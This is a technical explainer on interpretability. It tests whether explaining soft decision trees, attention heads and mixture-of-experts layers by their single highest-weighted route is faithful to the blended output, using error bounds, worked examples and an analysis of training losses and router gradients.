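# Explaining blended computations by their top-weighted route in soft trees, attention and mixture-of-experts models

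## What a blended computation is and what a top-route explanation claims

Many machine-learning models run several alternatives and add up the results, each multiplied by a weight. The alternatives are the leaves in a soft decision tree, the words of the text so far in a language model's attention mechanism, and small sub-networks called experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. We call each alternative a route and the weighted sum a blend. People often explain such models with a top-route explanation, which names only the route with the largest weight, as in "the model looked at this word" or "it sent the question to that expert". Such an explanation may or may not be a fair account of what the model computed.

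In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) report a real example from DeepSeekMoE, a language model built from mixture-of-experts layers. They gave the model a sentence about neural networks and large datasets. At each layer, they decoded the model's current best guess at the next word, first from the layer's full output and then from the layer's input plus the output of only the highest-weighted expert. The two guesses were roughly the same, and they state their conclusion in the paper's subtitle, "An Expert Is All You Need".

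The sum behind each of those guesses has nine terms. Each of these layers scores 64 experts for the current word, runs the six with the highest scores, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the six products. It also adds the outputs of two further experts that run on every word, and the vector (the list of numbers) that it started from. An explanation that names one expert therefore names only one of the nine terms, and the weight alone is not enough to tell whether the other eight are negligible or decisive.

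### The common form

All three kinds of system compute

y(x) = g₁(x)e₁(x) + g₂(x)e₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)eₙ(x)

where x is the input, eᵢ(x) is the output of route i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is never negative. The product gᵢ(x)eᵢ(x) is the route's contribution. Weight and contribution can come apart, since a large weight on a tiny output adds very little. Often the weights sum to one, which makes y a weighted average of the routes, but there are exceptions in both attention and expert layers.

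| System | Route | Weight | Output of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft decision tree | Leaf | Path probability | A value, or a distribution over classes |
| Attention head | Token | Attention weight | The token's value vector |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | Expert | Gate weight | The vector the expert computes |

An ordinary decision tree applies a yes-or-no test at every branching point, such as whether a feature is below a threshold, so each input reaches exactly one leaf. A soft tree replaces each test with a gate, a function that returns the probability of going right. In *Variational Boosted Soft Trees*, Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues (2023) define a leaf's path probability as the product of the gate probabilities along the path to it. They define the tree's output as the sum of all leaf outputs, weighted by their path probabilities.

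In a tree with two levels of gates, the root might send 0.6 of the weight right and 0.4 left. If the right-hand gate splits its share evenly, its two leaves get 0.30 each. If the left-hand gate sends nine tenths of its share to one leaf, that leaf gets 0.36 and the other gets 0.04. Following the likelier branch at each gate then misses the top leaf, because that leaf is on the left and the root sends more weight right.

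Soft trees differ in what their leaves hold. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), each leaf holds a probability distribution over the possible classes that doesn't change with the input. Frosst and Hinton classify their model as a hierarchical mixture of experts, so it is related to the expert layers described below, not merely analogous to them.

### Attention and experts inside a language model

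Attention and expert layers both occur in the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The hidden state after any layer therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward steps have added up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

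The weights in both steps usually come from a softmax, which turns any list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that sum to one:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its weights are never exactly zero, so every route it weights contributes unless that route's output is zero.

An attention head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. A token's score is the inner product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax of these scores gives the attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, passed through a final linear map. Each layer has many heads with separate weights, and it adds their outputs together. "The most attended token"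 is therefore the token that one head in one layer weights most heavily, and that weight may be small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes heads with an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the total weight on all tokens fall close to zero even though one token still has the largest weight.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. A router, usually a single linear map, scores every expert for each token. Top-k selection then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, which saves computation. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) contrasts this with dense gating, in which every expert gets a positive weight, much as every leaf does in a soft tree. Some models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's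 scores, so a ranking by gate weight leaves them out however much they add to the output.

The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 384 routed experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, and it runs six of the routed experts per token. In its first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's ID determines which routed experts run, so the surrounding text doesn't affect the selection.

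### Weights that sum to one and weights that do not

Models also differ in whether the selected experts' gate weights sum to one. The model in *OLMoE* (2024) takes a softmax over all 64 experts in a layer and uses the eight largest weights without rescaling them, so they sum to less than one. The gpt-oss models pick four experts first and take the softmax over those four, so their weights sum to one. This gives the same weights as taking a softmax over all the experts and then dividing each selected weight by the total of the selected weights. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) describes that division as common but leaves it out of its default setup.

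If the four selected weights are 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, they total 0.40, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Their ranking and ratios stay the same. But the top expert's weight is now half instead of a fifth, for the same router scores, and the layer adds an update 2.5 times as large to the residual stream. Comparing top weights across two models therefore requires first checking whether each model rescales them.

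The weights don't have to come from a softmax. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists as an alternative the sigmoid, which maps each expert's score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts. These weights need not sum to one unless the model rescales them.

### Systems that run only one route

Some systems, such as ordinary decision trees and the Switch Transformer, don't blend routes. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the Switch Transformer moved to top-1 routing, which uses one expert per token in each expert layer, to reduce communication overhead and simplify execution. For these systems, a top-route explanation identifies exactly which route ran, because only one did.

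The top-weighted route can still be a small part of the whole computation. Practitioners often combine decision trees by gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many trees, so a prediction depends on one leaf from each tree. The larger gpt-oss model, a transformer, has 36 layers, each with 64 attention heads and four active experts, so a token's final hidden state includes 144 weighted expert outputs and 2,304 head outputs. If the model ran only one expert per layer, there would still be 36 expert outputs, and each layer's input would still include what the earlier layers had added.

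A trained blend can also become a single-route system through hardening, which means using only the top route whenever the model runs. Frosst and Hinton did this with their tree. The top-route explanation is then exact for the hardened model, which may give different answers from the blend.

### Four claims in one explanation

"The model gave this answer because of expert 12" could mean any of four things, each with its own test.

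1. Largest weight: expert 12 had a larger weight than any other route. To test it, read off the weights and compare them.
2. Sufficiency: expert 12 alone would have given the same output. To test it, run only that route and compare the outputs.
3. Necessity: without expert 12 the output would have been different. To test it, remove that route, keep the others, and compare the outputs.
4. Nameable meaning: expert 12 stands for something a person can put into words, such as medicine. To test it, write the label down and use it to predict, on fresh inputs, when the route will lead.

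The first test takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. This is probably why so many explanations stop there. Testing sufficiency or necessity requires intervening in the model, and whether a route passes can depend on choices that a write-up should state. "The same output" might mean the same vector, the same next-token probabilities, or only the same winning token. A researcher who removes an expert can drop its share of the weight, redistribute it among the remaining experts, or give it to the next expert in the router's ranking.

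Sufficiency and necessity are also independent of each other. If every route returns the same output, and the weights sum to one after any removal, then each route is sufficient and none is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how researchers mistake sufficiency for necessity. They intervene on a component, see the behavior change, and report that they have found *the* mechanism, when other pathways might have worked equally well. In that paper, "sufficient" means only that an intervention shifts the output, whereas the second claim above requires the route to reproduce it. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a route is unused because it fails the necessity test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that redundant pathways can make a component dispensable under removal even though the model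 uses it.

The fourth claim is about many inputs, so no single prediction can establish it. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents evidence that experts in two open models respond to collections of largely unrelated features, contrary to the familiar picture of an expert that handles medical text and supplies medical knowledge. If so, a one-word label for an expert would often be wrong, even where the weights are perfectly accurate.

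### One true claim and three false ones

A model might blend three routes that each output a single number. It answers "Paris" if the blend is positive and "London" if it is negative.

| Route | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, so the answer is "Paris". Route A has the largest weight, so the first claim holds. A top-route explanation would therefore credit A with the answer, even though A is the only route that pushed toward "London". A alone gives a total of −1, which makes the answer "London", so A is not sufficient for "Paris". Without A, the total rises to 1.5, or to 2.5 if B and C take over its weight. The answer is "Paris" in either case, so A is not necessary. If A also has the largest weight on recipes, closing brackets and nineteenth-century dates, the fourth claim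 fails too, because no label shorter than that list would predict when A leads.

Removing A did change the output if "output" means the total rather than the answer. But if A's output were 0 instead of −1, the blend would be 1.5 with or without A's term, while A alone would give 0. A would then be neither sufficient nor necessary even by the strictest comparison, yet it would still have the largest weight. Trained models can come close to this. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note that an expert the router has selected may output a vector near zero. To find the text on which an expert is most active, they therefore measure the update it writes to the residual stream rather than its gate weight.

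## How far the top route can differ from the blend

The weight on the top route limits how wrong a top-route explanation can be. If the top route has 99% of the weight, the other routes can't change the output much unless their outputs are very far from the top route's. A little algebra makes this limit exact for leaves, tokens and experts.

### The basic bound

Suppose the weights sum to one and route 1 has the largest. Let r be the weighted average of the other routes' outputs. The blend is then

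y = g₁e₁ + (1 − g₁)r

and subtracting e₁ from both sides gives

y − e₁ = (1 − g₁)(r − e₁)

So the error from using the top route alone is the leftover weight, 1 − g₁, times the distance between e₁ and the average of the other outputs. That average can't be farther from e₁ than the farthest of those outputs, so the error is at most (1 − g₁) times the largest distance from e₁ to another route's output. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves both results for attention that keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. A top-route explanation is the case k = 1.

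The top route's output is close to the blend, even at a weight of 0.3, if all the routes return nearly the same vector. But a top weight of 0.95 may not be enough if another route's output is fifty times as long, because that output, with a weight of 0.05, contributes more than twice as much to the blend as the top route's. Tzachristas and colleagues also give a bound that uses the weighted spread of the outputs instead of the largest distance, so one distant output with a tiny weight doesn't make the bound useless.

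When the weights sum to less than one, as in OLMoE's expert layers, the bound still holds if we treat the missing weight as one more route whose output is zero.

The usual measure of distance between class distributions is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is never more than 1, so the distance between the blend and the top leaf is at most 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the top leaf's path probability. If p₁ is 0.9, the leaf and the blend differ by at most 0.1 on the probability of any class.

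### When the blend must predict the top leaf's class

Often only the predicted class matters. Suppose the top leaf's most probable class is c, and its margin over the leaf's runner-up is m. The top leaf adds at least p₁m to c's lead over any other class in the blend. The other leaves can reduce that lead by at most 1 − p₁, which happens if they put all their probability on one competing class. The blend must therefore predict c if p₁m is greater than 1 − p₁, or equivalently if

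p₁ > 1/(1 + m)

A leaf that gives one class a probability of 1 has a margin of 1, so any path probability above one half guarantees that the blend predicts the same class. With a margin of 0.5, the path probability must be above two thirds, and with a margin of 0.1, above 0.909. For example, suppose a leaf with dog at 0.55 and fox at 0.45 has a path probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to a leaf with fox at 1. The blend then has fox at 0.505 and dog at 0.495, so it predicts fox although the top leaf predicts dog.

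The blend may well agree with the top leaf at much lower path probabilities, but agreement is then no longer guaranteed and depends on what the other leaves hold.

### A tree with three different answers

Suppose a soft tree with two levels of gates classifies pictures of animals. For one picture, the root sends 0.55 of the weight left and 0.45 right. The left node splits its share 0.52 to 0.48 between leaves A and B, and the right node splits its share 0.9 to 0.1 between leaves C and D.

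| | Path probability | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 0.286 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Leaf B | 0.264 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Leaf C | 0.405 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Leaf D | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Blend | | 0.198 | 0.223 | 0.579 |

The greedy path, which takes the likelier branch at each gate, ends at leaf A, whose top class is cat. The most probable leaf is C, whose top class is dog. But the blend predicts fox by a wide margin, because every leaf gives fox a probability of at least 0.40.

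The total variation distance between C and the blend is 0.327, below the bound of 0.595. C is far from meeting the condition for the class guarantee, because its margin is only 0.1 and its path probability is 0.405. Explaining this prediction by the greedy path would give a different reason from explaining it by the top leaf, and neither reason would support the animal that the blend predicts.

### What the greedy path costs in practice

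In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) compared the greedy path with a rule that keeps every branch. Joy tested Jev, a commercial service, and Laya, a downloadable model with about 421 million parameters. Both return a probability for each option in a list. The 2,500 inputs came from three datasets whose labels form two-level trees. CLINC150, for instance, has ten domains (such as banking) with 15 user intents in each. Joy asked each system for the probabilities of the broad categories, then for the probabilities of the labels within each category.

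Hard routing follows the greedy path, picking the most probable category and then the most probable label within it. Full marginalization multiplies each label's probability within its category by the category's probability and picks the label with the largest product. Each label belongs to only one category, so no label's probability is a sum over several branches. Comparing the two methods therefore compares the greedy path with the most probable leaf (A and C in the tree above) and doesn't measure how far either is from a true blend.

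| Dataset | System | Hard routing | Full marginalization | Direct choice among all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 57.0% | 60.4% | 72.2% |
| TREC | Laya | 33.4% | 34.4% | 28.8% |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 64.6% | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 33.9% | 44.4% | 23.1% |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 65.9% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 32.9% | 33.0% | 23.8% |

Full marginalization was more accurate in all six cases, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. Joy gives no confidence intervals for these differences, and some are small enough to be noise, but the largest, on CLINC150, is not. Laya picked the wrong domain for 596 of the 1,000 inputs there, and keeping the other domains in the calculation corrected 106 of hard routing's errors and introduced one new error.

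Keeping every branch doesn't help if the right branch gets no weight. One input was a request for help paying an electricity bill. When Jev chose directly among all 150 intents, it gave the correct one, "pay bill", a recorded probability of 1. The dataset files bill payments under "banking", but when Jev chose among the domains, it favored "utility" and gave "banking" a recorded probability of zero. Every product under banking was therefore zero, and the final answer was "calculator". Jev picked the wrong domain for 317 of the CLINC150 inputs, which largely explains why both staged methods did so much worse than the direct choice.

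### Responsibility

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, use Bayes' rule to calculate each leaf's share of the credit for an outcome, such as fox. They multiply the leaf's path probability by the probability that the leaf gave to the outcome, then divide by the sum of these products over all leaves. The result, called the leaf's responsibility, takes the outcome into account, whereas the gates compute the path probabilities from the input alone.

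| Outcome | Leaf A | Leaf B | Leaf C | Leaf D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Leaf B is the most responsible for fox, although it is not on the greedy path and has only the third-largest path probability. Naming only B in an explanation would still leave out 59% of the credit.

Responsibility has a literal meaning here because a blend of distributions matches a simple random process. In *Mixtures-of-Experts*, Jacobs (2008) describes this process as picking a route at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then drawing an outcome from that route's distribution. If the example tree worked this way, about 579 of every 1,000 runs would end in fox. Of those, about 238 would pass through B, 182 through C, 114 through A and 45 through D. Exactly one leaf would produce each outcome, so the question of which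 route produced it would have a true answer. An ordinary soft tree computes the 0.579 directly, without drawing anything, but the outcome probabilities are identical, so the responsibilities still make sense.

At least one chip samples routes at random. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that forecasts low blood sugar using soft trees up to 12 levels deep. It calculates the first three levels exactly, then sends electrical pulses down the rest of the tree. At each node, a random number determines which branch a pulse takes, and counters at the leaves record the arrivals. The average over N sampled paths is an unbiased estimate of the blend, with a typical error proportional to 1/√N.

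In the example tree, the typical error in the probability of fox would be about 0.023 with 100 paths and 0.0023 with 10,000. But the most probable leaf always gives 0.45, which is off by 0.129.

### Cancellation between vectors

Attention heads and expert layers add vectors, and vectors can cancel. Suppose three routes have the following weights and outputs:

| Route | Weight | Output | Contribution |
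|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | (2, 0) | (0.80, 0) |
| 2 | 0.35 | (−2, 1) | (−0.70, 0.35) |
| 3 | 0.25 | (−1, 3) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| Blend | | | (−0.15, 1.10) |

The blend is at an angle of about 98 degrees to the top route's output. All three routes' contributions have almost the same length (about 0.8), but along the first coordinate the other two together more than cancel the top route's. Using the top route alone gives an error of 2.42, more than twice the length of the blend. The basic bound is 2.55, so this error is close to the largest possible for these weights and distances.

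Without the top route's contribution, the sum would be (−0.95, 1.10), which is longer than the blend, so the top route mainly shortened the output. Along the blend's direction, route 1 contributes −10% of the blend's length, route 2 contributes 40% and route 3 contributes 70%, which is the reverse of their order by weight.

Probabilities can't cancel in this way, because they are never negative. A leaf can only add to the probability of a class, so its share of the credit is always between 0 and 1.

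The random process doesn't carry over to vectors either. Drawing one of the three vectors at random, with the weights as probabilities, gives the right average, but the next layer receives the blend itself, and most layers are not linear. A later neuron that switched on only when the first coordinate exceeded 1 would not switch on for this blend, although it would for 40% of the random draws. So for a sum of vectors, the question "which route produced this output?" can't be answered the way it can for a blend of distributions. We can still ask what each route contributed, or what would happen without it.

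### How many rivals the top route has

All these bounds depend on the top weight, and in attention that weight depends heavily on how many tokens there are. If the top token's score is higher than those of n − 1 equal rivals by a gap d, its softmax weight is

g₁ = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−d))

| Number of tokens | Top weight at a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
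|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.955 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 0.702 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

A lead in attention score that gives a token almost all the weight among 8 tokens gives it about an eighth among 1,000. A heat map of attention weights could highlight that token in both cases.

Tzachristas and colleagues show that, for a given lead over the runner-up, the top token gets the least weight when all its rivals have equal scores. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) gives a bound that holds for text of any length. If the scores fall by at least γ with each further step away from the top token, using that token alone changes the output by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. With γ = 5, that is under 3% of the largest value.

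A later layer can also remove the remaining error. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects recipes for building transformers by hand, many of which need attention to look up a 0 or a 1 stored at one position. For texts of up to N tokens, a score gap of ln(8N), or about 9 for 1,000 tokens, keeps the retrieved number within 0.25 of the stored one, so the next feed-forward layer can round it. The top token is then enough to determine the rounded value, even though every other token still has some weight.

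### Why attention spreads out on long inputs

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) argues that a trained model can learn larger gaps only up to a point. The argument starts from the fact that if the highest and lowest scores among n tokens differ by at most δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. So if δ stays fixed while the text gets longer, every weight falls toward zero.

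They then prove that δ stays bounded in a broad class of transformers. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many possible input vectors. Feed-forward layers are continuous and softmax attention only takes weighted averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region that is the same for every text length. The scores are inner products of these bounded vectors, so they are bounded too. The proof assumes that attention covers the whole text and that the softmax has a nonzero temperature (which divides the scores, with smaller values giving sharper weights).

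Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and the attention weights became visibly more even as the sets grew. Adjusting the temperature to the input helped only slightly, raising accuracy with 16,384 items to 14.0%.

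How soon this matters depends on δ, and the theorem limits typical heads far more than the sharpest ones. The average δ measured across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, was 5.69 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, a head with this δ could give its top token a weight of at most 0.07, even if all the other tokens had the lowest score. But the largest δ in the same model was 14.78, which would allow a top weight above 0.99 at the same length. For such a head, the theorem rules out a majority weight only beyond about 2.6 million tokens.

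Hardening the trained model by setting the temperature to zero is a risky fix. It puts all the weight on the top-scoring token, but Veličković and colleagues point out that on large inputs the wrong token sometimes has the highest score. The hardened model then leaves out the right token entirely, while a blend would still include some of it.

### Rescaling scores as the text grows

A more common fix is to multiply the scores by a number that grows with the length of the text. In the equal-rivals formula, the gap needed for half the weight is ln(n − 1), which suggests that the multiplier should grow at about that rate. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which every token is equally similar to every other token and more similar to itself. It finds a sharp threshold when the multiplier is proportional to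 log n, below which the weights become nearly uniform and above which each token attends only to itself. The Qwen language models use a multiplier of this kind, while YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts, in effect uses (log n)².

Hayase and Karakida (2026) explain in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* why the proposed rules disagree. The critical multiplier depends on how many tokens have scores close to the top one. For each gap t, they count the tokens within t of the highest score and divide the logarithm of the count by t. The critical multiplier is the largest value over all gaps. If the multiplier is far below this value, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes as the text grows, and if it is far above, a single token takes all the weight. When the rivals all trail the top score by the same gap d, the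 critical multiplier is (log n)/d, which agrees with the simpler formula.

Since real attention heads have different patterns of close rivals, no single power of log n should suit all of them. In Hayase and Karakida's experiments, Qwen-7B-Chat did best with a power between 2 and 2.5 on texts longer than its training length. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers during training, the best-fitting power was only 0.4 to 0.5. This variation seems like a good reason to distrust any general claim that attention is "sharp" or "diffuse" on long texts.

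Attention can also concentrate on a few tokens, rather than on one or all of them. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies random keys on a sphere and finds a critical range in which a few of the keys nearest to the query share the weight, however long the text gets. In that range, the top token contributes meaningfully to the output, but so do several others.

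Attention can also be too concentrated. According to *SSA* (2025), very large input values can make a softmax put nearly all its weight on one token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. A top-route explanation would then describe that head's arithmetic accurately but mislead a reader who took the weight as a sign of relevance.

### The same dilution in trees and expert layers

In a soft tree, the greedy path's share of the weight shrinks with depth. If every gate on that path sends 0.9 of its weight along it, the leaf at the end has a path probability of 0.43 after eight levels and 0.28 after twelve. To keep 0.9 of the weight on one leaf after eight levels, the gates would have to average about 0.987.

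Expert layers largely avoid the problem, because top-k selection fixes the number of experts that share the weight. *DashAttention* (2026) proves for attention that a softmax over k scores can spread its weight over at most k routes, however many the model started with, and the proof also applies to routers. If a layer runs four experts and rescales their weights to sum to one, the top expert always gets at least a quarter of the weight. If its score is 2 higher than each of the other three, it gets 0.71. The basic bound then allows an error of up to 0.29 times the largest distance between the top expert's output and another's, so the bound depends as much on how different the experts' outputs are as on the router's scores.

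## How training makes routes compete or cooperate

The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, largely determines whether a blend's routes produce similar or very different outputs. Some losses push each route to produce the whole answer by itself. Others only require the sum of the routes to be right, so the top route alone may be a poor guide to the sum.

### Three losses for the same experts

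In an early paper on mixtures of experts, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, began from a loss that earlier systems had used, the error of the blend:

E_blend = |d − (p₁o₁ + … + pₙoₙ)|²

Here d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is its weight. To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so changing one expert changes the outputs that all the others need to produce. Experts trained this way cooperate well, but many tend to be active on every example.

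Jacobs and colleagues proposed taking the weighted sum of each expert's own error instead:

E_separate = p₁|d − o₁|² + … + pₙ|d − oₙ|²

Each expert now has to produce the whole output. The other experts can still affect how much weight that expert gets, but not which way its output should move.

If y is the blend, a little algebra gives

E_separate = E_blend + p₁|o₁ − y|² + … + pₙ|oₙ − y|²

so the separate error is the blend's error plus a penalty for disagreement among the experts. It also limits how wrong the top expert can be. Since p₁|d − o₁|² is one term of the sum, the top expert's squared error is at most E_separate/p₁. With a separate error of 0.01 and a top weight of 0.5, that is 0.02. The blend's error gives no such limit, because it can be zero however far each expert is from the target.

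For their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss, which worked better:

E_likelihood = −log(p₁exp(−½|d − o₁|²) + … + pₙexp(−½|d − oₙ|²))

Up to a constant, this is the negative log probability of the desired output if the system picks one expert at random and adds Gaussian noise to its output. Each expert's responsibility for the desired output replaces its weight in the update, so the experts that best fit an example learn the most from it.

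Suppose the desired output is 10. Expert 1 outputs 8 with a weight of 0.6, and expert 2 outputs 14 with a weight of 0.4, so the blend is 10.4. The table gives the push on each output (the negative gradient of the loss) and the weight on expert 1 that would minimize the loss if the outputs stayed fixed.

| Loss | Value | Push on expert 1 (now 8) | Push on expert 2 (now 14) | Best weight for expert 1 |
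|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.16 | −0.48 | −0.32 | 0.67 |
| Separate | 8.80 | +2.40 | −3.20 | 1 |
| Likelihood | 2.51 | +2.00 | −0.01 | 1 |

The blend is slightly too high, so the blend loss lowers both outputs, which moves expert 1 farther from the right answer. If only the weights can change, training stops when they reach two thirds and one third. The blend is then exactly 10, but the top expert alone still gives 8. The other two losses move both outputs toward 10 and shift weight to expert 1, because it is closer. The separate loss changes the worse expert more than the better one, whereas the likelihood loss barely changes the worse expert, leaving it free to learn other examples.

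The likelihood loss doesn't always make the top route match the blend, though. If the target for the same input is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the loss is lowest when one expert outputs a value near 0, another outputs a value near 10, and the two have equal weights. The blend is then about 5, which neither expert would output.

### What competition produced in early systems

Jacobs and colleagues tested the likelihood loss on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Each expert could separate vowels only with a straight line on a plot of two resonant frequencies. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with weights of practically zero on every example. The remaining experts divided the work in a way that is easy to describe, as some separated one pair of similar vowels and others separated the other pair. Still, two experts combined to form one slightly curved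 boundary, each supplying part of it.

Jordan and Jacobs extended this loss to a tree of gates. With two levels, the probability of an output y is

P(y) = Σᵢ gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ|ᵢ Pᵢⱼ(y)

where gᵢ is the weight of branch i, gⱼ|ᵢ is the share of that branch's weight that goes to expert j, and Pᵢⱼ(y) is the probability that this expert gives to y. Their training method alternates between two steps. It first computes every expert's responsibility for every training example. It then refits each expert separately, giving each example a weight equal to that responsibility, and refits the gates to predict the responsibilities from the input alone. No expert's fit in the second step depends on another expert's output.

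A tree of 16 experts was trained to predict the accelerations of a simulated robot arm. Before training, the responsibilities at each gate were about 0.5 for most examples, and during training they moved toward 0 or 1. The tree's error was 0.10, against 0.09 for an ordinary neural network of similar size, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. The tree needed 35 passes through the data, while the network needed 5,500. So competition reduced accuracy only slightly here, although responsibilities near 0 or 1 don't guarantee equally decisive gates, because the gates are computed without the correct answer.

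### Where trees and language models fall

Frosst and Hinton also score each leaf separately. As they describe it in words, their loss is the cross entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability:

L = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ × (−Σₖ Tₖ log Q_ℓₖ)

where P_ℓ is the path probability of leaf ℓ, Tₖ is the target probability of class k, and Q_ℓₖ is the leaf's probability for that class. (The equation printed in their paper takes the logarithm of a negative quantity, so the verbal description is the better guide.)

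This loss is much stricter than scoring the blend. In the animal tree of the previous section, the blend gives cat a probability of 0.198. If the picture showed a cat, the blend's loss would be −ln 0.198, or about 1.62, but Frosst and Hinton's loss would be infinite, because leaf C has a path probability of 0.405 and gives cat a probability of zero. Under their loss, one leaf can't make up for another's errors, which suits a model whose users will read only the top leaf.

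Not all soft trees use this loss. Cinquin and colleagues define their tree's likelihood over the whole mixture of leaves, as Jordan and Jacobs do. For classification, this likelihood equals the probability the blend gives the correct class, so the cat example above can occur.

Language models are at the cooperative end. Their loss is minus the log of the probability given to the actual next token, and that probability depends on an expert layer only through the layer's output, so the loss doesn't require any one expert to be sufficient. Training may still produce a layer in which the top expert supplies most of the output, but that has to be measured, since the loss would be just as low if several experts corrected one another. The same is true of attention, where later layers receive only the weighted sum of the value vectors.

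### The signal that reaches the router

The router has to learn its scores from this same loss. Let S be the set of selected experts, and suppose the softmax covers only those. The layer's output is

h = Σ_{j∈S} gⱼEⱼ

where Eⱼ is the output of expert j. If the score sᵢ of a selected expert rises slightly, its own weight increases at the rate gᵢ(1 − gᵢ), and the weight of every other selected expert j falls at the rate gᵢgⱼ. Adding up the effects on the output gives

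∂h/∂sᵢ = gᵢEᵢ − gᵢ Σ_{j∈S} gⱼEⱼ = gᵢ(Eᵢ − h)

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss C is then

∂C/∂sᵢ = gᵢ ∇ₕC · (Eᵢ − h)

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to an expert's score as the expert's weight times the inner product of two vectors: the loss gradient with respect to the blend, and the expert's output minus the blend. Training therefore raises an expert's score when its output differs from the blend in a direction that lowers the loss, whether or not the expert would do well alone.

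In the two-expert example, suppose expert 1 had a weight of 0.9. The blend would be 8.6, which is too low, so the blend loss would lower the score of expert 1 (off by 2) and raise the score of expert 2 (off by 4). The separate loss would do the opposite. A high gate weight in a language model is weak evidence that the expert is good on its own, because training never scored the expert alone.

The gradients over the selected experts always sum to zero, so they only shift weight among those experts. When the top expert has nearly all the weight, its output almost equals the blend and the other experts' weights are tiny, so every gradient is close to zero unless another expert's output is very large. With only one selected expert, the weight in this formula is always 1 and the gradient is exactly zero.

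An unselected expert gets no such signal, because the model never computes its output. In models such as OLMoE, which take the softmax over all experts and don't rescale the selected weights, an unselected expert's score does have a gradient, −gᵢ ∇ₕC · h, because raising the score shrinks the weights of the selected experts. But this gradient indicates only whether the layer's output should be larger or smaller, and doesn't depend on what the unselected expert would have computed.

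Yoon and colleagues argue that training can refine an early routing pattern without ever revealing that another set of experts would have been better. Their experiments with alternative routes suggest that this often happens on tokens that are hard for the model. The router's selection of an expert therefore doesn't show that the other experts were tried and did worse.

The derivation also applies to an attention head, with value vectors in place of expert outputs. But ordinary attention does not have this blind spot, because the softmax covers every token the head can attend to.

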